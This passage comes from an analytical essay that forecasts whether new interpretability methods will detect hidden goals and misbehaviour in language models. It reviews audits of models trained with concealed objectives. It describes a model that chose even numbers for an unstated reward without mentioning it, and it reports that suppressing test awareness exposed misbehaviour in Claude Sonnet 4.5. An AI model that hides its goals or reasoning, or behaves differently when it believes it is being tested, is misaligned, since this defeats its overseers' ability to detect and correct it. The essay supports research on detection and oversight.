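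A sparse dictionary did help in some audits. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, in 8 with the dictionary, and in 15 with two of the methods that need no access to activations. In other cases the dictionary produced the right clue but the agent didn't follow it up, so some of the shortfall may disappear as agents improve.

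Researchers deliberately trained all these behaviours into the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### The best result from each family

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closest to showing that a model uses a high-level concept found by a text decoder. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but told it in a hidden instruction that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the decoder's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and turned the difference into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a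 random change of the same kind.

The table compares this with the best results of the other families. "Simpler method" means any other method available for the same task, including just questioning the model.

| Method family | Best result on a high-level concept | Highest level reached | Better than simpler methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and examples of what excites a neuron | Neurons that detect harmful text and can steer a model | Use | No, trained classifiers usually detect better |
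| Input scores | None, since they rank inputs and don't show what the model represents | None | No |
| Probes and concept directions | Subtracting test awareness exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Use | Arguably, since ordinary tests had found none |
| Causal interventions and circuits | None of their own, though they supply the test of use for other families | None | No |
| Sparse dictionaries | Clues to hidden behaviours in audits | New data, in some cases | No |
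| Decomposed computations | Features for a hidden goal that researchers already knew about | Familiar data | No |
| Lenses and text decoders | A hidden goal found without training data, and the edited reward | Use, in a toy task | Yes, on one audited model |

No family has provided evidence of absence for any high-level concept.

### A combined forecast

The table gives a rough estimate of how often a new family beats simpler methods on high-level concepts. One of seven has clearly done so. With so few cases, a Jeffreys prior like the one used for the arrival rate is again a reasonable choice. For a proportion, it adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

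q = (1 + ½) / (7 + 1) ≈ 19%

Multiplying this by the 70% chance that a new family arrives within three years gives about 13%.

This is a little too low, because more than one family could arrive. If families arrive at a rate λ and each succeeds with probability q, successful families arrive at a rate qλ. The earlier formula then becomes

chance = 1 − (T / (T + qt))^(n + ½)

With n = 7 families in T = 17 years, q = 19% and t = 3 years, the result is 22%.

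Both inputs are uncertain. Giving probes credit for the steering result would bring the count to two successes and q to 31%. If the text decoder is excluded because its own developers tested it on a single planted goal, there are no successes and q is 6%. The arrival rate could plausibly range from one family every 4.7 years to one every 1.4 years.

| Rate of new families | No past success (q = 6%) | One (q = 19%) | Two (q = 31%) |
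|---|---|---|---|
| One every 4.7 years | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| Best estimate, one every 2.3 years | 8% | 22% | 33% |
| One every 1.4 years | 13% | 33% | 49% |

The forecast therefore ranges from 4% to 49%. The largest source of uncertainty is disagreement over whether two experiments count as past successes. At the best estimate of the arrival rate, the forecast ranges from 8% to 33% depending on that judgement. Varying the arrival rate while holding q at 19% gives a slightly narrower range, from 11% to 33%.

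These figures give the chance that a successful family arrives by the forecast date, even if its success only becomes visible later. Text decoders appeared in 2024 and found the hidden goal in 2026. If other families also take two years to show success, only those that arrive in the first year will do so in time, and the chance falls from 22% to 8%.

For evidence of absence, the record is zero successes in seven. The formula still gives an 8% chance of success over three years, but only because the prior adds half a success.

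### Would the method have worked before?

Six of the seven families appeared in the 14 years to the end of 2022. At that point, the formula would have given a 72% chance of another by the end of 2025, and one did appear in 2024, when researchers began to decompose computations. This is weak evidence for the formula, because it is a single success, the forecast was likely to come true anyway, and "family" was defined afterwards.

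The progress on high-level concepts came from older families of methods, not the new one. Researchers exposed Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour with a steering technique that was more than two years old. von Klinski and colleagues got their improvement by changing a probe's training data. Text decoders grew out of a family that dates from 2020. An observer who waited for new families would have missed all three advances, so 22% is best read as the chance of progress through a new family, and the chance of progress by any route must be higher.

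Counting text decoders as a separate family would turn one of these misses into a hit. The forecast would hardly change, because one success in eight families, at a slightly higher arrival rate, also gives 22%.

The rate may also not stay constant, now that AI agents do much of the experimental work. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If new method families also arrived twice as fast, the three-year chance would rise from 22% to 38%.

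There are reasons to make only part of that adjustment. METR measured how quickly models improve, not how quickly people learn to understand them. The number of interpretability papers has already grown enormously without a clear rise in the number of new families of methods. Faster research also produces new models sooner, and their internals may work differently. It also improves the simpler methods that an interpretability tool has to beat. For example, the AI agents that run experiments on neurons can also question a suspect model directly.

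The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Instead of method families, we could count the five interpretability tools that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent. None of them did better overall than the best methods that use only the model's text. Zero successes in five gives a q of 8% and a three-year chance of 10%. The five tools include activation oracles, which belong to the same family as the decoder that found the hidden goal, so whether that family counts as the record's one success depends on the test used.

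### Forecasts that people made

In April 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that an "MRI for AI", a dependable scan for faults such as deception, would arrive within five to ten years.

The 2027 goal is still open, but methods are a long way from it in December 2026. On the hidden-objective model, the best success rate without training data is about one in seven, and that was for a fault known to exist. Anthropic has made real progress in using the tools. Before Opus 4.6 was released, text decoders helped trace one of its odd behaviours to faulty training examples. It is too early to judge the longer bet. At the best estimates above, a new family has a 33% chance of beating simpler methods on high-level concepts within five years and a 54%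 chance within ten, and a dependable scan would require much more than beating simpler methods. Amodei evidently expected either faster progress than the historical rate suggests or progress from existing methods.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made predictions that were easier to score. In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its paper on a sparse dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability p. The paper would earn 1 − p points for each thing it did and lose p points for each thing it didn't. It scored −0.74, which means it achieved less than Casper had expected. The paper showed features that looked meaningful but did not do the harder things on the list, such as beating an established method of adapting a model.

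Casper's doubts have held up fairly well, since simpler methods beat dictionaries in most later comparisons. The main exception is the 2026 steering work, which used dictionaries with better-labelled entries.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was largely wrong to expect dictionary probes to generalise better than ordinary ones. By 2025 Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In its announcement that December, the team was a little less pessimistic, writing that near-complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach but might still be achieved with more time and investment.

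Nothing in 2026 has proved this view wrong. The successes with steering and text decoders are examples of the partial but useful understanding that the team said it would now pursue. Nanda did not change his mind after Cammarata's essay.

Cammarata moved in the opposite direction. After the discouraging neuron scores of 2023, he came to think the outlook "may be far better" than he had feared. His forecast is hard to evaluate because he gave no date or probability. The November measurements support his view about what single neurons respond to, but not yet about high-level concepts. His view would clearly succeed if a set of neurons revealed a model's hidden goal more often than questioning the model does, but nobody has reported such a set.
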